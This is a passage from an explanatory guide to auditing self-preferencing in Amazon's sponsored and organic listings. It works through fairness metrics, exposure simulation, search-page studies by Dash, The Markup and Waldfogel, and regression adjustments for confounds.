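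Here P_i is the split between the two groups in the top i places, and Q is the split in the whole list. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of shares is from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(g) × ln(P(g)/Q(g)), summed over the groups g.

Dividing by log₂ i gives the top of the list the most weight. Z is the largest value the sum could take given the sizes of the list and the group, so the score runs from 0 for proportional mixing to 1 for complete separation.

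Suppose a list has 100 products, ten of them own-brand, and five of those are in the top ten. The own-brand share there is 50% against 10% overall, so the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51. Dividing by log₂ 10 gives a contribution of about 0.15. If the top 20 contains six own-brand products, their share is 30% and the divergence is about 0.15, which divided by log₂ 20 gives a contribution of about 0.04. The top ten therefore contributes about four times as much as the top 20.

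To compare the two networks, the audit divided the sponsored ranking's score by the organic ranking's score and reported ratios of 7.8 and 7.6. No score can exceed 1, so the organic rankings must have scored below about 0.13, which is fairly close to proportional mixing.

For small departures from proportional mixing, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the departure. A sponsored ranking that was 2.8 times as far from proportional as the organic one at every cut-off would therefore produce a ratio of about 7.8. The ratio does not mean that Amazon had 7.8 times as many products near the top.

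The score also doesn't show whether own-brand products are over-represented or under-represented. In the list of 100 products, a top ten without any own-brand products has a divergence of about 0.11, which counts as unfairness just as over-representation does. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi note in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) that a close relative of rKL cannot distinguish equal biases in opposite directions. Interpreting the ratio therefore also requires the in-degree figures, which show that the sponsored lists moved towards Amazon's products.

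The score is also unstable when a group is small. With 17 own-brand batteries among 5,352 products, a random ranking would usually have none in its top ten, and the divergence for those ten positions would be 0.003. A single own-brand battery in the top ten raises it to 0.25, about 80 times as much. One popular AmazonBasics pack could therefore strongly affect the score, so the ratio for batteries is weaker evidence than the shares of slots.

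### Finding the centre of the network

A third measure uses the densely connected middle of each network, which someone following recommendations is likely to pass through repeatedly. A k-core is the largest part of a network in which every product has at least k links to other products in that part. To find it, the auditor removes every product with fewer than k links, and repeats this until every remaining product has at least k links to the others. A product's core number is the largest k for which it belongs to the k-core. The researchers examined how well Amazon's products were represented in the innermost cores of the two networks.

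Core numbers can miss changes in how many pages recommend a product, as the six batteries show. If each pair of connected products counts as having one link, regardless of the number or direction of the arrows between them, every battery has a core number of 3 in the organic network. In the sponsored network, D and E fall to 2 because each is linked to only two other products. A, B, C and F stay at 3 because they are all linked to one another. F's core number is therefore unchanged, although the number of pages that recommend it rises from one to five.

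When core numbers count links in both directions, as in this example, they include the recommendations on a product's own page, which don't bring shoppers to that product. Core numbers are therefore better for finding products that have dropped out of the densely linked part of the network than for measuring how strongly the shop promotes the ones that remain.

### Simulating a shopper

In-degree counts a link from a page that nobody visits the same as a link from a bestseller's page. To estimate exposure, the researchers used the random surfer model, which also underlies PageRank, an early method for ranking web pages by their links. The surfer starts at some product. At each step, it usually follows a recommendation on the current page, but with a fixed probability α it jumps to some other product instead. A product's exposure is its share of visits over a very long walk.

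In symbols, the exposure of product i is

E(i) = α × q(i) + (1 − α) × Σ E(j) × s(j, i), summed over all pages j that recommend i.

The first term represents the jumps, which network researchers call teleportation, and q(i) is the probability that a jump lands on i. The second term represents visits through recommendations, and s(j, i) is the probability that a surfer who follows a recommendation on page j chooses i.

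The researchers adapted both parts to a shop:

- **Jumps:** people often arrive at a popular product from a search or a friend's tip. The audit therefore made q(i) proportional to the number of reviews a product had, as a stand-in for its popularity.
- **Recommendations:** the halving of weights from one slider to the next follows the formula p(1 − p)^(t−1) for the t-th slider, with p = 0.5. On a page with 14 recommendations, the surfer picks each of the first seven 9.5% of the time and each of the other seven 4.8% of the time.

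The six-battery shop is small enough to work out completely. To keep it simple, let the jumps go to all six products equally, let the two recommendations on each page have equal weight, and set α at 0.15, a common choice in such studies. The shares of visits are then:

| Product | Organic exposure | Sponsored exposure | Sponsored ÷ organic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29.2% | 22.9% | 0.78 |
| B | 20.7% | 26.7% | 1.29 |
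| C | 23.7% | 13.8% | 0.58 |
| D | 12.6% | 2.5% | 0.20 |
| E | 7.9% | 2.5% | 0.32 |
| F (own brand) | 5.8% | 31.6% | 5.41 |

B has three links in both networks, yet its exposure rises by 29%, partly because F's page recommends it and far more surfers now reach F's page. In the sponsored network, surfers reach D and E only by jumping, so each has an exposure of one sixth of 15%, or 2.5%.

The value of α affects the size of the result. If the surfer jumps half the time, F's ratio falls from 5.4 to 2.4, and if it always jumps, recommendations no longer matter and every ratio is 1. Dash and colleagues tried values from 0 to 0.5 and found qualitatively similar results, so the direction of their findings does not depend on the choice of α within that range.

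The audit compares surfers who follow only organic recommendations with surfers who follow only ads, but real shoppers see both on one page. An auditor would need click data to combine the two, because shoppers may skip ads or not notice that they are ads.

### Comparing the two sets of exposures

The audit summarised the difference between the two sets of exposures with the same KL divergence that appears in rKL, this time summed over products instead of groups:

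ExpBias = Σ E_s(i) × ln(E_s(i)/E_o(i)).

E_s and E_o are the sponsored and organic exposures. The result is 0 if every product has the same exposure in both networks, and it grows as the two exposures diverge. For the six batteries it is about 0.40. F contributes 0.53, and the other five add up to −0.13. The measure gives most weight to products with large sponsored exposure, so F's gain affects the result much more than D's loss, even though D lost four-fifths of its exposure.

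The formula would give the same 0.40 if F belonged to an independent company with a large advertising budget. It measures how much advertising redistributes exposure, and favouritism is only one possible cause.

The researchers also sorted products into three groups by the ratio E_s/E_o, with a tolerance ε of 0.2. A product is under-exposed if its ratio is at most 0.8 (1 − ε), over-exposed if it is at least 1.2 (1 + ε), and adequately exposed if it is in between. The paper prints the first inequality reversed, which would make every product with a ratio above 0.8 under-exposed. In the example, A, C, D and E are under-exposed and B and F are over-exposed.

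Advertising alone can leave many products under-exposed, so the share of under-exposed products does not measure the harm that own brands do. Exposure adds up to 100% in each network, so when a few products gain a lot, many others have to lose. A battery with no sponsored links gets visits in the sponsored network only from jumps. If jumps are equally common in both networks, its sponsored exposure falls below 0.8 of its organic exposure as soon as organic links add more than a quarter to the visits that jumps bring. With α at 0.15, links bring more than five times as many visits as jumps on average. Most of the 4,357 third-party batteries without sponsored recommendations are therefore probably under-exposed, and probably would be even if Amazon had no batteries of its own.

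Recommendation algorithms also spread exposure very unevenly without advertising. In *FaiRIR*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) ran two well-known algorithms on Amazon reviews of 10,429 phones and accessories. The most exposed quarter of the products received 75% of the exposure, and only 6 to 7% of products had exposure in line with their average rating. An auditor who finds many neglected products therefore has to show that the sponsored list made the problem worse.

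Adding up exposure by brand shows which companies gained and which lost, so auditors can compare Amazon with each of the other 1,122 battery brands. If a large rival that advertises heavily gained as much as Amazon did, ad spending would be a more likely explanation than special treatment. But Amazon's position in the ad auction differs from any rival's, since it may not pay for its ads in the ordinary way.

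### How much the design can support

The crawl covered most of both categories, so the shares of slots are close to a full count for the session when the data was collected. Even with only 17 own-brand batteries, the audit can establish that Amazon had about 16% of the sponsored slots then. It is less certain that the figure describes other days, other accounts or Amazon's practices in general.

The large number of recommendations makes the results look more precise than they are. If the 54,377 sponsored battery slots were independent draws, the margin of error on Amazon's 16% share of them would be about 0.3 percentage points. But they are not independent, because a single campaign can fill hundreds of slots. If they were equivalent to only 100 independent draws, the margin would be about seven points. The low end of that range, about 9%, would still be well above Amazon's 1.3% share of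 the organic slots.

The backpack result is less certain. Amazon's share rose by less than three points, from about 1.9% to 4.6%. By the same rough reasoning, the slots would have to be equivalent to about 250 independent decisions for that gap to exceed the margin of error. They may well be, since the category has 1,593 brands, but a single crawl isn't enough to tell.

The researchers may also have seen more products that Amazon stores and ships itself because they used a Prime account. That would affect the gap between the organic and sponsored lists only if the two systems respond differently to Prime membership.

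Averages over a whole category also mix products that do not compete. If the battery category includes both AA cells and button cells, a button cell may have few recommendations because it would be useful on few pages. Amazon may have chosen to make the most popular types of battery, which would raise the average for its own products in both lists. The paper then fit a regression to test whether own-brand status still predicts promotion after adjusting for other product attributes.

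Finally, the data are nearly six years old or older, and the market has since changed. At the time, Cloudtail, one of Amazon's Indian joint ventures, was the seller behind many offers on the site. Dash and colleagues note that it stopped selling on Amazon in 2022.

### Extensions since 2021

No one appears to have repeated the battery and backpack crawl. The 2024 paper by Dash and colleagues does not add independent support because it reanalysed the existing battery data. It also left out the backpacks, where the gap was smaller.

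The closest follow-up, *Auditing the Grid-Based Placement of Private Label Products* (Jaiswal, Vunnam and colleagues, 2024), covers search pages. The team, which included several of the earlier researchers, criticised the 2021 audit for collecting only one snapshot and not testing how shoppers respond. They ran 41 searches on Amazon.in and 60 on Flipkart, the other large Indian marketplace, repeating each search twice a day for ten days without logging in.

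On average, Amazon's own brands filled 15.2% of the advertising slots on the first page of results but made up about 5% of all the products the searches returned. Flipkart's own brands filled 4.5% of its first-page advertising slots and made up about 3% of its products. Flipkart's own brands appeared more often in organic slots, whereas Amazon's were concentrated in the rows reserved for ads.

The 20 snapshots make it unlikely that Amazon's figure came from one unusual day. The result varied widely by product type, from 2.9% of first-page ads for furniture to about 26% for home decor. An audit of only two categories could therefore give a figure far from the average in either direction, and results for batteries and backpacks may not hold for Amazon's whole Indian shop.

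Amazon had told the US House subcommittee that its own brands took up only 2 to 3% of its advertising space. Jaiswal and colleagues found 11.7% across all the result pages they collected. Both figures can be true, because Amazon's covers all the space eligible for advertising on its site, while theirs covers 41 popular searches in India. They acknowledge this limit and argue that the first page matters most, since few shoppers look past it.

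To test how shoppers respond, the researchers built mock shops and asked 68 people recruited online to choose products. Some saw the results in the real site's order, and others saw the same products in random order. In the version based on Amazon's pages, which 29 people used, own-brand products received about three times as many clicks in the original order as in the random order. The mock shop hid customer ratings and "sponsored" labels, which made position more influential than it would be on the real site. The random order also shuffled the organic results, so the experiment measures the combined effect of organic and sponsored placement.

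Later writers sometimes claim more than the 2021 audit's data can support. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites it as evidence that Amazon's recommendations favour its own products over "comparable third-party offerings". But the average in-degrees compare 17 Amazon batteries with every other battery on the site, regardless of type, price, popularity or whether the maker advertised. They show a large disparity in the sponsored lists of one country's site. Whether that disparity holds between comparable products depends on the adjustments that follow.

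## Comparing sponsored and organic results on search pages

The organic row on a product page holds a few dozen items at most. If an advertised product is missing from that row, an auditor can't tell whether it ranked just below the cutoff or thousands of places lower. A search produces a much longer organic ranking, so the auditor can look up where an advertised product ranks for the same query. The auditor can also compare the ads with the organic results on price and customer rating.

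In a 2024 audit, Dash and colleagues compared organic and sponsored search results on Amazon's US, Indian, German and French sites. Their 4,800 searches returned more than 2 million organic results and 638,000 sponsored ones, so ads made up about 21% of the total. The paper's figure of nearly 30% is the number of ads divided by the number of organic results.

### Finding an ad's place in the organic ranking

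The researchers focused on the ads that appeared above the first organic result, usually two or three per search. A search for baby wipes on Amazon.com, for example, returned four ads above the organic results. One of those products was also the second organic result, so its organic rank was two. The other three were not among the top five organic results.

The table covers the 50 queries that the researchers ran four times in each country with a product category selected. "Top ads" are those above the first organic result.

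| | US | India | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that opened with an ad | 77.0% | 83.5% | 89.0% | 88.5% |
| Top ads missing from the first organic page | 73.4% | 57.6% | 65.1% | 63.4% |
| Top ads missing from the first three organic pages | 64.6% | 43.7% | 48.4% | 52.6% |

On the default setting, between 38% (India) and 54% (Germany) of the ads at the top of the page were for products missing from the first three pages of organic results. Amazon's own algorithm therefore ranked many of the advertised products far down. But a quarter of the top ads in the US, and more than 40% in India, were for products that also appeared in the organic results on the first page.

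Dash and colleagues also report that the average organic rank of the top ads was worse than 100 for most searches. That average is less reliable because products missing from the organic results count as ranking last, and the lists averaged about 5,350 products in India and 490 in Germany. If a search opens with three ads whose products rank 5th, 20th and nowhere, their average rank is about 1,790 in India and 172 in Germany, although the ads are equally relevant in both countries. Even on the default setting, where lists stopped at 306 products, one missing product among three ads pushes the average above 100.

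The shares in the table mostly avoid this problem, since an absent product counts as beyond the third page whatever its exact rank. Another solution is to record only that the product ranks below the last visible result. Waldfogel (2024) did this in *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny* with a censored regression, a statistical model for values known only to lie beyond some limit. He found that Amazon's own brands fell about 10 positions among the products that appeared in the results, and about 20 when the model included the absent ones.

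Amazon's organic ranking is a convenient standard for judging its ads because it draws on clicks and purchases that outsiders cannot see, and because Amazon can't easily call its own ranking unfair. But the ranking favours products that have already sold well, and their makers have less need to advertise. Advertised products would therefore come from further down the ranking even if they were all excellent. A low organic rank suggests that a product has a weaker record for that query than the products its ad displaced, but it doesn't show that shoppers would like it less.

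### Comparing the top ads with the top organic results

To compare prices and ratings, Dash and colleagues matched the ads above the first organic result with the same number of top-ranked organic results. In the baby wipes search, the four ads cost an average of $25.80, 37% more than the $18.83 average for the first four organic results.

The next table uses the same 50 queries and counts only the searches whose first result was an ad. The second row is recalculated from the paper's percentages.

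| | US | India | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads cost more on average | 70.8% | 77.2% | 80.9% | 74.0% |
| Ads cost at least 1.5 times as much | 45% | 42% | 57% | 36% |
| Ads had a lower average rating | 43.5% | 47.3% | 57.3% | 59.9% |

The paper states that the ads cost at least 1.5 times as much as the organic results in more than half of cases, but that figure leaves out every search in which the ads were cheaper. In the US, for example, 154 searches had an ad as the first result. The ads were more expensive in 109 of them and cost at least 1.5 times as much in 69. The paper's 63% is 69 out of 109, but the share of all 154 searches is 45%. When all searches with an ad as the first result are counted, the share exceeds half only in Germany.

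The paper also describes the top ads as lower in quality than the organic results in most cases, but this was true only in Germany and France. In the 1,000 default searches per country, which give a steadier estimate with a margin of error of about three and a half points, the ads had lower ratings in 57% of German cases and 59% of French ones. The shares for the US (49%) and India (48%) are too close to half to show a difference. The measure also ignores the size of the gap, so an ad that averages 4.3 stars against 4.4 counts the same as one that averages a whole star lower.

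The prices are per listing, not per unit. For example, a $26 box of 1,000 wipes costs less per wipe (2.6 cents) than a $19 box of 600 (3.2 cents). Advertisers may prefer to promote large packs or premium models, in which case the price gap is weak evidence about value for money. The Markup left price out of its analysis of Amazon's search results for this reason.

A larger dataset also shows that sponsored products cost more, but it suggests a smaller gap. Yu (2024), in *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*, collected more than a million Amazon search pages over two months in 2022 and compared ads with organic products in similar positions on the same page. Products in the top ads cost 16% more on average. Dash and colleagues instead counted the searches that passed a threshold, so both results can be right.

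Yu also found that ads make less established products more visible, which is Amazon's defence of them. Dash and colleagues doubted that defence because 46% to 60% of the top ads were for products with at least 1,000 customer ratings. The median product in their data had between 8 ratings (India) and 57 (US). But their lists included hundreds or thousands of mostly obscure products, so almost anything near the top of a page would look well established by comparison. Together, the two papers suggest that advertised products are better known than most of the catalogue but less well known than the organic results around them.

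Sponsored products can cost more and be less popular than organic results without making shoppers worse off overall. Yu built a model of shoppers, sellers and Amazon and simulated the shop without ads. Consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond what they pay, rose by 12.6%. But the model also predicted that Amazon would make up for the lost revenue by raising its sales commission by 4.7 percentage points, leaving shoppers 4.3% worse off than with ads. The model leaves out the relevance scores in Amazon's auction, so it may understate the benefits of ads. A field experiment on retail advertising, summarised by Columbia Business School (2025), also provides some support for such benefits.

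### Amazon's own brands in the top spot

The Markup's 2021 investigation looked at which products get the first slot on the page. The reporters analysed the 3,492 Amazon.com searches in their sample, using their own catalogue of Amazon's brands and exclusives. They chose the top-left slot because it is the only one that keeps its place on every screen size. They then compared each group's share of the top spots with its share of all the product slots:

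| | Share of product slots | Share of top spots |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored products | 17.3% | 59.7% |
| Amazon brands and exclusives | 5.8% | 19.5% |
| Competing brands | 76.9% | 20.8% |

Amazon's products took the top spot almost as often as the organic listings of all competing brands, which had 13 times as many slots. Competing products that Amazon neither sold nor shipped filled 5.8% of the slots, the same share as Amazon's products, but took only 4.2% of the top spots. In a second sample of 1,217 searches, Amazon's products took 24.9% of the top spots and 8.2% of the slots, although the reporters had based those queries on Amazon's own brand pages.

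Of the Amazon products in the top spot, 83.9% carried the label "featured from our brands", which The Markup counted as organic. If an auditor counted them as sponsored instead, Amazon's products would hold the top spot organically in only about 3% of searches, or roughly 110, while competing brands would still hold it in 20.8%. Amazon would then have about 13% of the organic top spots, while its products filled at most 7% of all organic slots. The disparity would fall from more than three to one to about two to one, and would be based on far fewer searches.

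Quality could explain some of the disparity, so the reporters compared star ratings and review counts. When an Amazon product came first, it had a lower rating than competing brands further down the page in 65.3% of cases, fewer reviews in 51.7%, and both in 28%. Amazon's ranking may rely on other signals, such as sales and return rates, that outsiders cannot check.

### Predicting which of two products comes first

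The Markup also trained a model to tell the first organic product on a page from the second. The data consisted of 1,415 such pairs. For each pair, the model had seven pieces of information, called features:

- the difference in star rating
- the difference in the number of reviews
- whether each product was among the three most clicked for any of a million popular searches
- whether Amazon sold it
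- whether Amazon shipped it
- whether it was an Amazon brand or exclusive
- a random number, as a control

The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases using a series of questions, such as "Does product A have more reviews than product B?" The reporters built 500 trees, each from a random part of the data and limited to three questions in a row. The majority vote of the trees determined which product the model predicted would come first, a choice that random guessing would get right half the time. To test the model, the reporters divided the pairs into ten parts, trained it on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every part.

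They then removed one feature at a time and retrained the model, a procedure called an ablation study:

| Features available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All seven | 73.2% |
| All but own-brand status | 63.5% |
| All but the difference in reviews | 69.9% |
| All but the difference in star rating | 71.9% |
| All but the random number | 72.3% |
| Own-brand status only | 70.7% |

Without own-brand status, the model got about ten more pairs wrong in every hundred. Removing the random number, which cannot contain any information about ranking, lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, so the similar losses for star rating and for whether Amazon sold or shipped the product may be noise. The 3.3-point loss for reviews is also uncertain, because accuracy varied between the ten tests with a standard deviation of 2.6 to 4.7 points.

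The 9.7-point drop measures how much worse the model performs when it has to rely on the other six features. It doesn't mean that own-brand status makes up 9.7% of Amazon's formula, or that a product's chance of coming first would rise by that much if Amazon bought the brand. Amazon sells most of its own brands itself, so the "sold by Amazon" feature can partly stand in for own-brand status, and the drop may understate how closely ranking follows brand.

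Leaving price and sales out of a model that predicts rankings can make brand look like a cause when it isn't. Suppose Amazon's tissues are cheaper than a rival's and more shoppers buy them. An algorithm that ranked only on sales would put Amazon's tissues first. The model would learn that Amazon's products tend to come first, and removing the brand feature would lower its accuracy, just as it would if the algorithm used brand.

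The "featured" products cause another problem. About 1,407 of The Markup's searches had something other than an ad in the top spot. That is very close to the number of pairs, 1,415, so the two sets are probably almost the same. If so, a "featured" product came first in about 40% of the pairs, and the model may have learned mainly that Amazon puts its labelled promotions at the top, which an auditor can see without a model. Retraining it without those pairs would show whether own-brand status also predicts the order of the ordinary results.

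### Amazon's reply

Amazon did not dispute The Markup's data or analysis. A spokesperson, Nell Rona, wrote that the company does not favour its store brands through search, and that the "featured from our brands" listings are "merchandising placements" rather than search results or advertisements. Rona wrote that Amazon selects them using a variety of signals, but named only one, relevance to the shopper's query. Amazon declined to answer dozens of specific questions.

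The distinction matters legally, because US law requires advertisements to be disclosed. It also weakens the claim that Amazon's search algorithm favours its brands, since most of the top spots The Markup counted did not, according to Amazon, come from that algorithm. But Amazon's brands and their rivals were still not treated equally. In about one search in six, the first product on the page was in a slot for Amazon's own brands. A rival could not have won that slot with better reviews, and might not have been able to buy it. In 2020, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that Amazon was reserving the top spot for its own brands across dozens of search terms. Amazon told ProPublica that this was a normal part of retail.

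*Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) found that Amazon's brands rank above observably similar products. An Amazon spokesperson replied that the study "misrepresents the difference between search results and merchandising placements" (Washington Examiner, *Amazon preferences its products over competitors’ in search, new research finds*).

Despite the dispute, an auditor can report the share of the whole page that goes to Amazon's brands, because that share does not depend on what the company calls the slots.

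### The layout of ads on Amazon and Flipkart

The audit of Amazon.in and Flipkart by Jaiswal and colleagues also mapped the positions of ad slots on the page. Amazon's first page was a grid of 15 rows of four products, with ads in rows 1, 6 and 15. Flipkart's had ten rows of four, with ads in the first two positions and the whole right-hand column. Each layout had 12 ad slots. Own brands filled 15.2% of these slots on Amazon and 4.5% on Flipkart, an average of nearly two per first page on Amazon and about half of one on Flipkart.

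Flipkart's own-brand products clustered in the top four rows, mostly in organic positions, so an audit of ads alone would miss much of what Flipkart does for its brands.

In the researchers' mock shops, 62.5% of choices on the Amazon version came from the first row. Amazon's own brands received 25 orders there in Amazon's arrangement and 7 in a random one, more than three times as many. On the Flipkart version, shoppers ordered 66 own-brand products in the original arrangement and 72 in the random one, so Flipkart's arrangement gave its brands no measurable advantage. If similar numbers of people used both Amazon arrangements, independent orders would rarely split as unevenly as 25 to 7 by chance. But the test was small, and one person may have placed several of the orders.

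The researchers then checked whether the orders matched two patterns known from studies of image search. In middle bias, people look more at the middle columns of a grid. In slower decay, attention falls off more gradually from row to row than it does in a list. Orders on the Amazon version correlated moderately with middle bias (0.40). Jaiswal and colleagues also link Flipkart's layout to slower decay, but that correlation was only 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few orders. Their suggestion that both companies exploit known viewing habits therefore has some support for Amazon but very little for Flipkart.

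### Changes since these audits

The number of ads in Amazon's search grid has been stable for several years. Yu's pages from 2022 usually had 12 sponsored positions out of 60. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* found the same 12 on Amazon.com between April 2024 and April 2025, and 6 out of 22 in electronics, which has a single-column layout. In October 2025, Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) counted about 24% sponsored listings on the first page for "batteries" on Amazon.com and about a quarter on Walmart.com, though each figure came from a single search.

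The grid leaves out banners and the sliding rows of products that Amazon places around it. The Markup calculated that including these rows would have raised the sponsored share of products on the pages in its 2021 study from 17% to 32%. An auditor who wants to know how much of a page is sponsored should count these rows, even though their position varies between searches.

The position of Amazon's own brands has changed much more. Waldfogel ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites from June 2023 to March 2024 and saved the first three pages of results. Until October 2023, Amazon's products had an average rank of about 40, compared with about 70 for other products. That month, Amazon's average worsened to nearly 50, while the average for other products stayed the same. The share of Amazon's available products that appeared in the results fell from about 55% to 45%.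 The eight other common brands he tracked, including Logitech and Samsung, kept roughly the same position.

The change came weeks after two legal developments. In September 2023, the EU designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" under its Digital Markets Act, which bars gatekeepers from ranking their own products more favourably than similar third-party ones. The FTC sued Amazon the same month, alleging among other things that its search results favoured its own products. That case is separate from the FTC's 2026 suit over ad auctions. Amazon made the change in the EU, the US and other countries, not only where the new rules applied.

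Amazon was also discontinuing some of its brands at the time, but Waldfogel's counts of which products appeared covered only those still on sale. He does not treat the earlier ranking as proof of favouritism, because Amazon's products may have had qualities he could not observe. Such qualities are less likely to explain a sudden change, because they are unlikely to have worsened everywhere in the same month. In March 2024, Amazon stated in its EU compliance report that its ranking processes "operate in an unbiased manner". Waldfogel points out that if this was true, the more favourable ranking before October 2023 was biased.

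The number of Amazon products in the top 30 positions fell by about half. This may be because Amazon removed many of its "featured from our brands" placements, but Waldfogel did not separate these from other results. The Markup's figures from January 2021 and the Indian audits predate the change, so they are not reliable estimates of how Amazon ranks its brands in 2026.

Shoppers can now bypass the search page by asking Amazon's AI assistant, which the company renamed from Rufus to Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings* reports on a study that asked the assistant 1,963 questions such as "what is the best queen mattress?" and compared its 12,810 recommendations with the results of searches such as "queen mattress". It found that 63.9% of the recommendations were outside the organic top ten, 40.9% were nowhere on the results page, and 14.3%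 were for products with an ad on that page. About a quarter of the recommendations that did appear on the page were therefore advertised there, which is close to the usual share of ads in the grid, so the assistant does not seem to have favoured advertisers.

The study used a single US account in May and June 2026, and the company that ran it sells services to brands that want to appear in such answers. Part of the gap may also come from the wording, since asking for the best mattress differs from searching for mattresses. Amazon has also sold ads inside the assistant since May, so auditors can compare sponsored and organic results there too.

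## Adjusting for differences between advertised and unadvertised products

In the Indian battery audit, Amazon's own products held about 16% of the sponsored slots and 1.3% of the organic ones. Favouritism could cause this gap, but so could an ordinary advertising campaign. The campaign would be a confound, a factor other than the suspected cause that differs between two groups and could produce the gap between them. Auditors adjust for confounds by comparing only similar products, or by fitting a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant.

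### The main confounds and their direction

Pairing the lists removes confounds that affect both equally. Differences that affect only the sponsored list, or affect it more strongly, can still bias the comparison. The main candidates are listed below. The US figures come from search data that Farronato and colleagues gathered in 2022 for their study of Amazon's rankings.

- Who advertises: nearly all of Amazon's batteries appeared in ads and most others did not, which inflates the own-brand advantage.
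- Bids and budgets: if Amazon's brands bid more than their rivals or have no budget limit, this inflates the advantage too.
- Relevance: own brands with a strong record gain from the auction's relevance scores, but the organic list rewards the same record, so part of the effect cancels out.
- Eligibility: a platform may advertise an offer only if its seller holds the buy box, the part of the product page with the purchase button. Amazon is the only seller of its own brands, so it never loses that box to a competing seller. Such a rule would favour own brands.
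- Fulfilment: Amazon stores and ships its own products. Fast delivery attracts clicks, which helps own brands in both lists.
- Price: own brands averaged $26 in the US data and other products $38. Low prices attract clicks, but a cheap product also earns less per sale, so its seller can afford less per click. The effect on the sponsored list could go either way.
- Rating: the averages were 4.52 stars for own brands and 4.48 for the rest, so this helps own brands only slightly.
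- Sales history: own brands had about 20,000 customer ratings each and other products about 7,600. Past sales help in both lists, although earlier promotion may have produced some of them.
- Stock: a product that sells out disappears from both lists. If Amazon keeps its own brands better stocked, this raises their counts.

Since most of these favour own brands, an unadjusted gap is more likely to overstate favouritism than to understate it.

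Bids are the hardest of these to observe. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* used a partial substitute, the data firm Jungle Scout's suggested bid per click for each search term. Researchers can use it to gauge how strongly sellers compete for a search, but not to tell whether Amazon outbid a particular rival, because it is the same for every product in the search.

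### Counting only the advertised products

The simplest adjustment is to compare only products that could have appeared in a slot. Dash and colleagues (2024) recounted the battery data this way. They dropped the 4,357 third-party batteries that never appeared in a sponsored slot, leaving 978 to compare with 16 of Amazon's 17 batteries.

| Average recommendations per product | Organic | Sponsored | Sponsored ÷ organic |
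|---|---|---|---|
| All own-brand batteries | 46 | 520 | 11.3 |
| All third-party batteries | 11 | 9 | 0.82 |
| Own-brand batteries with a sponsored slot | 46 | 553 | 12.0 |
| Third-party batteries with a sponsored slot | 13 | 46 | 3.5 |

Across the whole category, Amazon's products received 11.3 times as many recommendations in sponsored lists as in organic lists, while other companies' products received 0.82 times as many, giving Amazon a relative advantage of about 14-fold. Among products that appeared in at least one sponsored slot, the multipliers were 12.0 and 3.5, and the relative advantage fell to about 3.4-fold. Most of the 14-fold advantage therefore came from third-party batteries that never appeared in an ad.

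The backpack gap was smaller, at about 2.4-fold, and the same correction could remove much of it. The 2021 audit doesn't give averages for advertised backpacks alone, but it reports that more than half of the third-party backpacks had no sponsored recommendations. The rest must then have averaged at least 104 sponsored recommendations, compared with 52 across all third-party backpacks. If their organic average was also about a fifth higher, as it was for batteries, Amazon's relative advantage would be at most 1.5-fold.

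However, the recount excludes every product that never appeared, including those whose makers bid and always lost, because they look the same as products that nobody advertised. If the auction favoured Amazon, the rivals it hurt most would be left out of the comparison. If makers had advertised 2,000 third-party batteries and 978 of them had won a slot, the sponsored average for advertised products would be about 23, and Amazon's relative advantage would be about sevenfold. The true advantage depends on how many makers placed bids, and could be anywhere from 3.4-fold to 14-fold.

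For each Amazon search, Waldfogel counted a product as eligible in a given week if it had appeared in the results within the previous 30 days and would appear again within the next 30. This removed discontinued products but kept those that Amazon still sold and was not showing that week. About three-quarters of the October 2023 decline in the ranking of Amazon's brands came from changes in which products appeared. An auditor who made the mistake of following only the products that stayed in the results would have seen about a quarter of the decline. Waldfogel's method requires repeated crawls, which the battery audit did not have.

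The right pool of products also depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know whether the auction treats bidders equally should compare only products that took part in it. But Amazon may not pay for its ads in the ordinary way, and free advertising would itself be a form of self-preferencing. Restricting the comparison to advertised products would then remove part of what the auditor wants to measure. *Self-Preferencing in E-Commerce Marketplaces* (Long and Amaldoss, 2024) models when a platform would favour its own brand in sponsored slots and finds that doing so hurts consumers.

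### The regression in the 2021 audit

The 2021 audit adjusted for several traits at once. For each product, Dash and colleagues modelled the number of pages that recommended it, using a separate regression for each list. These counts are very uneven, since most batteries had no sponsored recommendations and a few had hundreds. Poisson regression, the standard model for counts, assumes that the variance equals the mean, which is far from true here. The researchers therefore used negative binomial regression, which allows the variance to be larger. It models the logarithm of the expected count:

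ln(expected recommendations) = b₀ + b₁ × own brand + b₂ × Amazon fulfilment + b₃ × product rating + …

"Own brand" was 1 for Amazon's products and 0 for all others. The other traits were the product's number of ratings, the seller's rating and the seller's number of ratings. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives a multiplier for the expected number of recommendations. The own-brand coefficient for sponsored batteries was 2.738, and e^2.738 is about 15.5. So if a third-party battery would be expected to get four sponsored recommendations, an own-brand battery with the same other traits would be expected to get about 62.

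The table converts the main coefficients. The two rating rows give the effect of a rating one unit higher.

| Trait | Backpacks, organic | Backpacks, sponsored | Batteries, organic | Batteries, sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own brand | 0.83 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 15.5 |
| Amazon fulfilment | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Product rating | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Seller rating | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

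Dividing the sponsored multiplier by the organic one gives a relative advantage of about 5.9 for own-brand batteries and 2.5 for own-brand backpacks. This adjustment reduces the battery disparity from 14-fold to about sixfold and leaves the backpack disparity almost unchanged. The ratio is more informative than either multiplier alone because it cancels out the effect of any hidden trait, such as an attractive design, that raises organic and sponsored recommendations by the same factor.

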